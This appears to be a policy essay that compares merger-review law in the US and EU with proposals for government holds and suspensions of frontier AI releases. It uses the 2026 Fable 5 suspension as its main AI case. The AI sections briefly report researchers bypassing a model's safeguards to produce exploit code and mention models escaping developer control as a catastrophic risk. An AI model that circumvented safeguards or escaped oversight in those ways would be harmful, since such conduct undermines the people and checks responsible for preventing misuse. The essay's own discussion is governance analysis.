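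It is unclear whether the FTC still sends the letters. In 2021 it declined to say how many it had sent or whether it would publish a count, according to White & Case's *Federal Trade Commission’s Pre-Consummation Warning Letters Signal New Risk*. A company that receives one has little reason to publicize it. A buyer would most want to know how often a letter led to a lawsuit, but nobody outside the agency can work that out without a count.

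### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook, now called Meta, agreed in April 2012 to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for about $1 billion. The FTC issued a second request, then ended its investigation in August without challenging the deal, but reserved the right to act later. Facebook completed the purchase in September.

The FTC sued on 9 December 2020, more than eight years afterward. It claimed that Facebook had kept an illegal monopoly in personal social networking by buying Instagram and, in 2014, the messaging service WhatsApp, and asked a court to make the company give up both. The earlier review did not bar the suit, but the delay weakened it, because to get that order the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, in spring 2025. By then people were spending much of their time on TikTok, which did not exist in 2012. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg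 ruled that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and that the FTC had failed to prove a current monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The ruling shows that the right to sue at any time can lose its value while the agency waits. It does not settle whether the Instagram deal harmed competition in 2012, and it was not a direct test of a late challenge under merger law, because the FTC sued under the law against monopolies. More than forty states sued on the same day as the FTC, but Boasberg dismissed their case in 2021 because they had waited too long. That defense generally does not work against the federal government.

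A faster challenge can succeed. In September 2017 the Justice Department sued the manufacturer Parker-Hannifin, seven months after the company closed its purchase of Clarcor. The department had let the waiting period end without a second request. Within three months Parker-Hannifin agreed to sell Clarcor's aviation fuel filter business, the part that had worried the department.

### Illumina and Grail

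Illumina makes machines that read DNA. In September 2020 it agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, a company it had founded and spun off. Grail was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Its potential rivals needed Illumina's machines, so regulators feared that Illumina would charge those rivals more or give them worse service.

The FTC challenged the deal in March 2021 before its own administrative judge. It also asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, but dropped the request in May because a European Commission review already barred closing. Illumina closed the deal anyway on 18 August 2021. This was a lawful closing at risk in the United States, but it broke the European rule against closing during a review, unless Illumina was right that the Commission had no jurisdiction over a company with no European sales.

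| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | The Commission orders Illumina to keep Grail separate |
| September 2022 | The FTC's administrative judge rules for Illumina; days later the Commission prohibits the deal |
| April 2023 | The FTC's commissioners overrule their judge and order divestiture |
| July 2023 | The Commission fines Illumina €432 million for closing early |
| October 2023 | The Commission orders Illumina to undo the deal |
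| December 2023 | An American appeals court sets aside the FTC's order but accepts most of its reasoning; Illumina says it will give up Grail |
| June 2024 | Illumina spins Grail off to its own shareholders |
| September 2024 | The European Union's highest court rules that the Commission had no jurisdiction |

The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine. Illumina had been right about jurisdiction, but it won ten weeks after giving up Grail. A company that closes at risk may therefore lose the business it bought even if the regulator had no power over the deal. The threat of a fine did not stop Illumina from closing, and the Commission found that it had weighed the fine against the fee it would owe Grail if the deal collapsed.

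The Commission's most useful measure was probably its order of October 2021, which kept Grail a separate business under its own managers. Illumina could therefore spin it off much more easily than companies usually can after combining their operations. If an agency lets companies close before it has decided, such an order keeps a later break-up practical, but it also delays any benefit of the merger.

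### Should expiry be final?

One reason to allow a lawsuit after the wait ends is that staff who have had thirty days with a filing know little about how customers will fare. Price rises or new internal documents may later show that they misjudged the deal. If staff could never sue later, they would also have good reason to issue a second request whenever they had doubts, and many companies with harmless deals would wait months longer.

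However, a buyer invests in what it has bought. Facebook spent eight years building Instagram into a far larger business before the FTC sued. An agency reviewing an old deal may also mistake the effects of the buyer's good management for those of the merger, since failed deals rarely attract its attention. New officials can also reopen a deal because they disagree with their predecessors, even when the facts haven't changed.

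A time limit would answer much of this objection. Congress could give the agencies two years to challenge a reported deal after a completed review, with an exception for companies that hid evidence. That limit would have barred the Instagram suit but not the one against Parker-Hannifin. Some harm takes longer than two years to appear, and the government would have to deal with it under the law against monopolies. The argument for a limit is weaker for unfinished reviews, because the companies knew nobody had reached a conclusion.

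### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners doing defensive security work. No formal hold preceded the launch, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards.

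The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, which led Anthropic to shut off both models worldwide.

The government was reacting to a report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that exploited a flaw. The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker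 Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has not published its own assessment.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department justified a ban on all foreign nationals by citing a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China. Customers who query a hosted model also never receive its weights, so it is uncertain whether anything has been exported. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

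On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The suspension lasted 18 days if counted until the controls were lifted, or 19 if counted until Fable returned. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, although no American law requires a model to be approved before release.

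The shutdown affected customers immediately. Software built on Fable got error messages, according to the unofficial newsletter Claude Marketplaces, while new chat sessions fell back to older models such as Opus 4.8. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers. It sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "existential". The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) also reports that the order, which was meant to protect security, cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was still testing the models' safety.

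Legion dropped its suit once access returned, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said every company building on American AI still faced the threat of "arbitrary disruption". Customers also got a slightly worse product back, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

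### Release at risk

A merging company that closes at risk might be sued, but it can keep operating while it defends itself, an interval Anthropic did not have. A statute could let a developer release a hosted model when a hold ends and preserve the government's power to order a withdrawal, but the statute should specify what evidence the government needs and how quickly a judge must review the order.

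The evidence needed to order a withdrawal could depend on whether the examiner had finished its review when the hold ended. On the last day, the examiner would have to state whether it had finished and list any tests still under way. This would improve on the FTC's letters, which gave companies no such detail. If the examiner had finished, the government would need new evidence to order a withdrawal. Otherwise, it could also rely on the results of the outstanding tests, but only for a fixed period of perhaps ninety days, so that customers would know how long to keep a substitute ready.

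A new way around the safeguards would count as new evidence, but most such workarounds are too minor to justify a shutdown. Anthropic has proposed scoring them on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others can find them. The dispute over Fable was mainly about the first. A government could use a similar scale if it did its own scoring. It could order a fix or limit access to vetted users when the score is moderate, and order an immediate shutdown only in the worst cases. It could also require developers to keep an earlier model running during the ninety days, for much the same reason that the Commission made Illumina keep Grail separate.

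If a developer publishes a model's weights after the waiting period ends without clearance, the public bears nearly all the risk, because nobody can recall the weights. A developer whose review is unfinished should therefore be allowed to host the model but not to publish its weights. To keep a slow office from blocking publication forever, the developer could ask a judge to set a deadline for the remaining tests.

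### Monitoring after a silent expiry

A developer that releases a hosted model after an unfinished review should have to watch for the dangers the examiner did not have time to test. It can do this because every request passes through its computers. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for thirty days to investigate misuse, which it says hurts its relations with customers. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing. A statute could require developers to report significant jailbreaks by a deadline, perhaps two days for the most serious.

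Thirty days of records would not be enough for a ninety-day follow-up, since an investigator who learned of an attack on day eighty could not look back to its beginning. Keeping everything for ninety days would expose far more private material. The developer could instead keep for ninety days only the conversations its filters had flagged, but it would then lose the records of attacks the filters had missed.

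The examiner should also be required to finish the outstanding tests by the end of the ninety days and tell the developer the results, or give up the right to rely on them. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers do not follow the voluntary process. Without a deadline for the examiner, even a developer that followed the process would not know when the government had finished with its model.

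A developer that has published weights cannot see how people use them. It can still test the most popular modified versions, collect reports of misuse and warn the makers of vulnerable software. The warnings would help only if the makers could fix the flaws before attackers exploited them.

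## Court injunctions and administrative prohibitions

Companies take a merger waiting period seriously mainly because the government can move to block the merger before the period ends. An American agency has to persuade a federal judge to stop a merger, whereas the European Commission can prohibit one by its own decision. The AI proposals of 2026 also differ on whether the government would need a court order to stop a release.

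### Two routes to an American court

The Justice Department sues under section 15 of the Clayton Act, which lets federal courts "prevent and restrain" violations. It usually asks for a permanent injunction, and one judge decides after a trial whether the merger is illegal. The FTC can try that question in its own administrative court, so it asks a federal judge, under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, only to hold the deal until the administrative case ends. The judge weighs how likely the FTC is to ultimately win against the "equities", meaning the harm that delay would do to the public and the companies.

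The government has to prove its case in both court and administrative proceedings, but it can start with a presumption. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) the Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that a merger is illegal if it gives one company an unduly large share of a concentrated market. The companies can answer with evidence that the shares are misleading, for instance because new competitors would soon enter. The government then needs further evidence, and it loses if the judge remains unpersuaded.

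The FTC relied on this presumption in 2025 when it tried to stop GTCR, an investment firm, from buying Surmodics for $627 million. Surmodics makes coatings for medical devices, and GTCR already owned most of a competitor, Biocoat. A&O Shearman's *Northern District of Illinois Denies FTC’s Request to Block GTCR Acquisition* describes the FTC's argument that market shares alone made the deal presumptively illegal. The agency also argued that new competitors would need specialized factories, millions of dollars of research and a safety record. GTCR agreed to sell some of Biocoat's assets, and on 10 November Judge Jeffrey Cummings refused the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration FTC’s First Merger Challenge Fails as Court Accepts Parties’ “Fix”*, he found that the FTC and the two states suing with it had not shown enough to block the revised deal.

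That case took eight months from the March complaint, which WilmerHale's *Litigating the Fix in Merger Cases* (2025) describes. It was fast compared with ordinary litigation. Faegre Drinker (2026), which represented Surmodics, recalls an accelerated exchange of evidence and an eight-day trial. The FTC's case against Edwards Lifesciences, which wanted to buy the heart valve company JenaValve for $945 million, took about five months. Judge Rudolph Contreras granted the injunction on 9 January 2026.

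Edwards gave up the deal after the injunction, as A&O Shearman's *Federal District Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Pre-Commercial Heart Valve Acquisition* (2026) reports. Most companies do the same, because an administrative case can take years (the one against Illumina took two, from complaint to the commissioners' order) and few buyers can keep their financing and the seller's staff in place for that long. If the court denies the injunction, the companies are free to close, and GTCR announced that it would do so promptly. The preliminary ruling therefore usually decides whether the deal goes ahead, although the judge has only assessed the FTC's chances of winning the administrative case.

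The agencies take few mergers to a ruling. White & Case's *Merger enforcement by the numbers* (2026) counts three new challenges in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, with one win (Edwards), one loss (GTCR) and one case pending. McDermott Will & Schulte's *5 lessons learned from US litigation wins/losses in 2025* (2026) lists four FTC defeats in 2025 alone, but three came in older cases, including the monopoly suit against Meta. Neither count is strong evidence of how well judges decide mergers, because the agencies choose which deals to challenge and companies with the weakest cases tend to give up before trial.

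### The Commission's power to prohibit

Under the EU Merger Regulation, companies may not close a reportable deal until the Commission clears it. The Commission can prohibit a deal under Article 8 if it concludes that the deal would significantly impede competition. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission must show that harm is more likely than not. But the Commission first decides whether it has met that standard, and companies that disagree have to challenge the decision in the General Court.

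The Commission has prohibited just over thirty of the roughly 9,000 mergers notified to it since 1990. The count of prohibitions excludes deals that companies withdrew because they expected a prohibition or changed to avoid one.

Court review can come too late to save a deal. In January 2013 the European Commission prohibited the delivery company UPS from buying its Dutch rival TNT. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in March 2017 because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of an economic model it relied on. By then TNT belonged to FedEx. UPS sued for damages in the same court and lost.

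Judges have still improved the Commission's work. In 2002 they annulled three prohibitions within five months, partly because of weak economic evidence. The Commission then appointed a chief economist and set up internal panels to test its cases. These changes came too late to help the companies in those three cases, but they benefited later ones.

### Microsoft and Activision

In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. Microsoft makes the Xbox console, and Activision owned *Call of Duty*, one of the best-selling games on Sony's competing PlayStation. Microsoft also had a strong position in cloud gaming, in which players stream games that run on remote servers.

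The FTC opened an administrative case against Microsoft's purchase of Activision in December 2022. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can forbid mergers itself, decided to prohibit the deal on 26 April 2023 because of its effect on cloud gaming. The European Commission approved it in May, after Microsoft promised free ten-year licences that would let European players stream Activision's games on competing services.

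On 12 June the FTC asked a federal court in San Francisco for a preliminary injunction, because it feared that Microsoft would close the merger before the administrative trial. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley heard five days of evidence and denied the request on 10 July, 28 days after the FTC filed it. She held that the FTC had not shown it was likely to prove that the merger would substantially lessen competition. Microsoft had promised to keep *Call of Duty* on PlayStation for ten years and had signed agreements to bring it to other platforms. An appeals court upheld her decision in May 2025, and the FTC dropped its administrative case that month.

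The British prohibition remained in force after the American ruling. Microsoft had appealed to a specialist tribunal, but then returned to the CMA with a different deal. The publisher Ubisoft would get the rights to stream Activision's games outside the European Economic Area, including all new releases for the next fifteen years. The CMA accepted this, and Microsoft completed the acquisition on 13 October 2023, 170 days after the original prohibition.

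The CMA got a real change to the deal, while the FTC got nothing from the court. This is imperfect evidence that a power to prohibit achieves more, because the CMA had dropped its concerns about consoles, which were central to the FTC's case. The European Commission also had the power to prohibit the deal, but it saw benefits in the licences that the CMA had found inadequate. The difference between those two decisions came from how officials judged the same market.

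### The case for each design

An agency that can prohibit a deal itself has more influence over the terms than one that must ask a court to block it. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *GTCR/Surmodics Decision Endorses the “I Did It My Way” Approach*, the FTC on 13 August 2025 rejected GTCR's offer to sell assets, and the companies took the modified deal to the judge and won. Before the European Commission, they would have had to improve the offer or abandon the deal. This added influence is good for competition if the agency is right that the offer is inadequate. If the agency is wrong, the companies give up more than the law requires, and no judge reviews the bargain.

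At first sight, the agency also has the advantage in expertise. Its economists may have followed an industry for years, while a judge may never have heard a merger case. But a judge gives the other side's experts equal attention, and the agency has to explain its theory to someone who did not help develop it. The Commission's defeats in 2002 suggest that specialists need this kind of challenge. Generalist judges can also handle quite speculative technical questions. In the Edwards case, according to Weil's *FTC’s first successful judicial challenge to a pipeline-to-pipeline merger*, the products were still years from regulatory approval, and no court had previously blocked such a merger at the FTC's request.

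A judge is more independent of the government than an agency head whom a president can dismiss. Some agencies do withstand political pressure. In 2019 the European Commission prohibited the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, even though the French and German governments wanted it. A national ministry would find it harder to defy its own government.

An agency with the power to prohibit mergers can issue an order in an afternoon, but the companies may then wait years for a court to correct it. In the American system, the agency must ask a judge to block the deal. The trial adds months to a contested case, but the best argument for injunctions is that the companies get an outside decision while they can still complete the merger. The best argument for letting the agency prohibit mergers itself is that a rushed judge may allow one that nobody can later undo, because the agency could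 not prove its prediction in time.

### Who could stop an AI model

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October 2026, follows the American merger design closely. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

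Outside evaluators would examine the developers regularly and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even after such a report, Commerce could not suspend a model without a judge's ruling, and none of the published accounts mentions a deadline for that ruling.

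The FRONTIER Act has almost the same damage thresholds, but the Secretary of Commerce would act first. Section 8 of the bill (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let the Secretary issue a provisional order suspending a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. An official chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing, and the government would have to show "adequate evidence". No court could review the provisional order during this time, except on a constitutional claim.

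The Secretary could then issue a 90-day final order and renew it any number of times, making a new finding each time. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the model would normally stay suspended during the case. The judge could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge asks whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, as reported, the government would have to convince the judge that the danger is real.

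| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When a judge would be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before the model has to stop |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | After a final order, up to 45 days into the suspension |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government (agency not reported) | After the government blocks a release, if the company sues |
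| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Not reported |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Not reported |

The Senate draft is the least settled. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays an account from two Senate aides and others close to the talks that, under the draft, the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe and a company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have, and nobody had published a text. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators running the talks, blocked Warner's bill later that month and called for "independent judges", but the reported draft would involve a judge only after the government had acted. He may regard that as enough, or he may want the draft to move closer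 to Anthropic's.

The AI Kill Switch Act concerns models already in use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would tell Homeland Security about serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have covered the earlier Hugging Face attack.

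### What happened when officials acted alone

The suspension of Fable 5 is the best available test of these designs. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. No court could have heard both sides in that time. The speed would have been valuable if the danger had been severe. But the suspension ended before any judge ruled on it, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could also end before a ruling.

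The FRONTIER Act would at least require the Secretary to name the danger and state what would end the suspension. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except under section 8. This might not prevent another order like the one in June, because an official could cite national security under the export rules instead. Anthropic's draft would reportedly bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own. The company has an obvious interest in such a rule. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

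Anthropic had also been in conflict with the administration for months. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* describes how the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with it, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A developer in that position has good reason to want a judge involved early, though none of this proves that the June suspension was retaliation. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the Pentagon's restrictions, but an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt them. Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would avoid such conflicting rulings by sending every case to the same district court.

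The recent use of renewable 90-day emergency orders is troubling. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run in an emergency. The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024, and 61 in the last two years. In May 2025, one of these orders required a Michigan coal plant that was due to retire in a week to stay available for 90 days. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the order in 2026, long after the 90 days had passed. According to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), the court held that the power was for immediate emergencies, not long-term planning.

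Benesch expects courts to decide for themselves whether there is a genuine emergency in such cases. They might read "imminent catastrophic risk" just as strictly. The FRONTIER Act also calls for quick court review and defines the danger more narrowly than the energy law does, so its orders would probably be harder to renew routinely. But if a court corrected the Secretary only after a final order, the developer would still lose months, and by then its model could be outdated.

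### Could a judge decide in time?

The Microsoft case suggests that a judge can decide a complicated technical dispute in four weeks, but the FTC had already investigated for well over a year and written its complaint. An AI examiner who found a serious problem on day 25 of a 30-day hold would have five days to prepare a case. The lack of time would limit the government's ability to gather evidence more than the judge's ability to review it.

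A temporary restraining order could fill the gap. Judges can issue one within a day or two on limited evidence. If the other side has had no chance to respond, the order generally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same length for good cause. If the government filed on day 25 and the judge took as long as Corley did, the ruling would come on day 53. The developer would lose about three weeks beyond the original hold, but it would have a judge's decision on the danger itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might wait 45 days before it could even ask for one. At the pace of the Edwards case, however, the ruling would take five months, and even a developer that won might no longer want to release the model. A statute would therefore need to set a deadline for the judge as well as for the examiner.

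Each side would present its test results, and the court could appoint its own expert to repeat the disputed tests, so the judge would not have to test the model. In the dispute over Fable, an expert could have checked within days whether weaker models produced the same exploit. Some of the evidence would be classified. Judges can examine such material in private, but it would be harder to let the developer's lawyers see enough of it to reply.

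A claim that a model might escape its developer's control is much harder to prove, because specialists have no accepted way to measure that risk. If the government always had to prove the danger in full, it would probably lose such cases, including some in which it was right. Congress could partly address this by adapting merger law's presumption, so that a specified test result shifts the burden to the developer. For example, if a model without safeguards carried out a complete attack on a realistic copy of a power company's network, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The presumption would be only as good as the test, so the developer should be able to challenge the test itself, as merging companies challenge an agency's market definition.

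A temporary restraining order should be easier to get when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because no court could recall them afterward. The order should also stay in force while the government appeals.

Constitutional law may give Congress a reason to require early court review. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably does not cover model weights. If it did cover models in some way, they would expect courts to treat a release restriction as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing, and probably to allow it with proper safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor could hold back a film only briefly before going to court and bore the burden of proof there, and the court had to decide promptly. An AI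 statute could similarly let the Commerce Department stop a release at once for up to 14 days, with the order lapsing unless a judge extended it.

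## The two phases of European merger review

If the European Commission doesn't decide on a merger by the deadline, the deal counts as approved. The Commission gives every notified merger a short first review, Phase I, and opens a much longer Phase II for the few that raise "serious doubts". The Council of the European Union set these rules in *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the EU Merger Regulation.

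### Which deals companies must notify

The American filing test starts from the value of the deal. The European test ignores it and looks at the companies' annual sales. Companies must notify a merger if their combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the European Union. A second test covers somewhat smaller companies that operate in several countries:

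- combined worldwide sales above €2.5 billion
- EU sales above €100 million for each of at least two companies
- in at least three member states, combined sales above €100 million, with at least two companies selling more than €25 million each

Neither test applies if every company makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state. That country's authority can then review the deal. The Regulation sets these amounts in euros and, unlike the American law, does not adjust them each year.

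A test based on sales covers many harmless deals between big companies and misses the purchase of a promising company that sells nothing yet, such as Grail. National authorities can refer some smaller deals to the Commission under Article 22. Since the 2024 ruling in the Illumina case, as Justus and colleagues explain, a country with a merger law can refer a deal below the EU thresholds only if that law covers the deal. Luxembourg, which has no merger law, can still refer deals. Referrals are rare, with 52 requests between 1990 and May 2025, but one of the four Phase II investigations opened in 2025 concerned a deal referred by Austria and the Netherlands, Universal Music's purchase of the music company Downtown.

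### The ban on closing

Article 7 forbids companies to close a notifiable deal until the Commission has cleared it or missed its deadline. European companies that follow the rules therefore never have to decide whether to close at risk, whereas American companies do.

There are two main exceptions. A bidder for a listed company may buy the shares during the review if it notifies the deal promptly and does not vote them. The Commission can also let companies close early, after weighing the harm from delay against the threat to competition. It had done so 140 times by May 2025, but only once in 2024.

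The ban also covers taking control informally. According to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), officials told the media group Vivendi in 2025 of a preliminary finding that it appeared to have exercised decisive influence over its target, Lagardère, before completing the purchase.

### Phase I and "serious doubts"

Phase I lasts 25 working days, counted from the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. It extends to 35 if the companies offer remedies (a sale of assets or a promise about conduct) or if a member state asks to take over the case, which it must do within 15 working days. Officials question the companies, their customers and their competitors, and publish a notice of each notification so that outsiders can comment. Because simple and complicated deals get the same period, the Commission does much of the work in talks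 before notification, according to Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2025), in *Merger Control 2025*.

Most deals get only a routine check under the simplified procedure, which is for companies that do not operate in the same or related markets, or that have very small market shares (European Commission, 2021). In 2025 the Commission used it for 325 of its 370 merger decisions, or 88%.

At the end of Phase I, the Commission must clear the deal if it has no serious doubts and open Phase II if it does. The Regulation does not define "serious doubts", but they must concern whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition, which is the final legal test. Opening Phase II takes much less evidence than prohibiting a merger, because the Commission needs only a serious question it has not been able to answer. As a rough guide, the Regulation's preamble states that a market share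 of 25% or less suggests the deal is harmless.

Phase I can end with some facts unsettled. In 2026 the European Commission cleared a joint venture between Airbus and Air France to maintain A350 aircraft components, even though officials could not verify the claimed savings during Phase I. They thought the savings plausible, and presumably saw no serious harm that the savings would need to offset.

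### Phase II and the calendar

Phase II lasts 90 working days, or 105 if the companies offer remedies 55 or more working days after it opens, which gives officials time to test a late offer. The companies can ask for more time once, in the first 15 working days, and the Commission can add time later if the companies agree. These extensions cannot exceed 20 working days in total, so Phase II can last at most 125 working days.

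Suppose two pairs of companies notify their deals on Monday 1 March 2027, the filing date in the American example. On the last day of Phase I, the Commission clears one deal and opens Phase II for the other.

| Period | Working days | Weeks, ignoring holidays | Last day in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 25 | 5 | 8 April |
| Phase I, extended | 35 | 7 | 22 April |
| Phase II, opened on 8 April | 90 | 18 | 18 August |
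| Phase II with late remedies | 105 | 21 | 8 September |
| Phase II with late remedies and every extension | 125 | 25 | 6 October |

The dates account for Belgium's national day on 21 July and the Commission's holidays at Easter, Ascension and Whitsun, following the pattern of the 2028 list in Official Journal of the European Union (2026). An extra holiday would delay the later dates by a day. Easter alone removes three working days from Phase I, so the first pair of companies may close 38 days after notifying.

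The second pair would have until 29 April to ask for more time, and an offer of remedies on or after 29 June would add the fifteen days. If they used every extension, the decision would be due 219 days after notification, close to the 214 days that the American companies in the earlier example waited after a second request. But the American total depended on how long the companies took to comply, whereas the European companies could have worked out the latest decision date on the day they notified, unless the Commission suspended the period.

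Under Article 10(6), if the Commission misses its deadline in either phase, the merger is treated as cleared, whereas a merger is not approved when the American waiting period expires. European clearance is also hard to undo. The Commission can revoke a decision only if it was based on false information from one of the companies, if it was obtained by deceit, or if the companies broke an obligation attached to it. By May 2025, the Commission had revoked one clearance in almost 35 years.

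### How many deals reach Phase II

The Commission counts its decisions from September 1990, when the first merger regulation took effect. The table uses the running totals in European Commission (2025) and, for 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Shares are percentages of the deals notified in each period.

| Period | Notified | Cleared in Phase I without remedies | Cleared with remedies, either phase | Sent to Phase II | Prohibited | Withdrawn, either phase |
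|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 to May 2025 | 9,647 | 89.7% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 2022 | 371 | 95.4% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 356 | 89.9% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 392 | 99.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 2025 | 384 | At most 94.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0% | None in Phase II; Phase I not reported |

The shares overlap, because a deal sent to Phase II may later be cleared with remedies. Some decisions also concern deals notified the year before, which partly explains the very high clearance figure for 2024.

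From 2016 to 2025, the Commission sent 70 of 3,807 notified deals to Phase II, or 1.8%. Over the same ten fiscal years, the American agencies issued second requests in 509 investigations, or 2.3% of reported transactions. These rates aren't quite comparable, because the Commission also cleared 112 deals with remedies in Phase I during those years. In the United States, most deals with problems that serious would probably have received a second request before the companies agreed to a remedy. Adding these deals raises the European share to 4.8%.

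A low rate may mean that most notified deals are harmless. The sales thresholds make this likely, since two large companies have to notify even if they never compete, and the heavy use of the simplified procedure also suggests it. The rate may also reflect good screening. Of the 304 deals sent to Phase II by May 2025, the Commission cleared 65 without changes, cleared 151 with remedies and prohibited 33, and the companies withdrew 56. Most deals that raised serious doubts were therefore changed or failed. But the officials who had the doubts also judged whether they were right, which weakens this as evidence of good screening.

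Some harmful deals never appear in the rate because companies may drop a merger when their lawyers expect a prohibition. Nobody can count these deals, and withdrawals give only a partial idea of how many there are. By May 2025 companies had withdrawn 257 notified deals, nearly eight for every prohibition, but companies also give up deals for other reasons. In 2025, for example, the Commission approved UniCredit's bid for a rival bank, Banco BPM, but UniCredit abandoned it because of conditions set by the Italian government.

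The rate also doesn't measure how many harmful mergers the Commission has missed. In 1999 it sent 7.2% of notified deals to Phase II, about seven times the share in 2025. The share may have fallen because companies learned to avoid the worst deals or fix them early, or because the Commission became too lenient. To find out, researchers would have to track prices and quality after clearance, as Wollmann did for American dialysis clinics. Outcomes from a single year are even less informative. Dechert reports that a fifth of significant EU investigations ended in a blocked or abandoned deal in 2024 and none did in 2025, but 2024 had only ten such investigations, so the difference is two deals.

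### Two phases for an AI hold

A two-phase hold would let examiners clear ordinary models quickly and spend longer on worrying ones. The first phase could last thirty days, close to the 25 working days used in Europe. The second could last sixty days, which would allow several weeks of specialist testing and keep the whole hold to ninety days. Europe's second phase lasts 18 weeks, which would be very long for a product that may be outdated within months.

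This design would also make release by default less risky, because an examiner with a worrying but incomplete result on the last day could open the second phase by explaining in writing what remained in doubt. A model would then be released by default after thirty days only if the examiner had found nothing serious or had barely examined it. An understaffed office might still barely examine some models, so Khan's objection would still partly apply.

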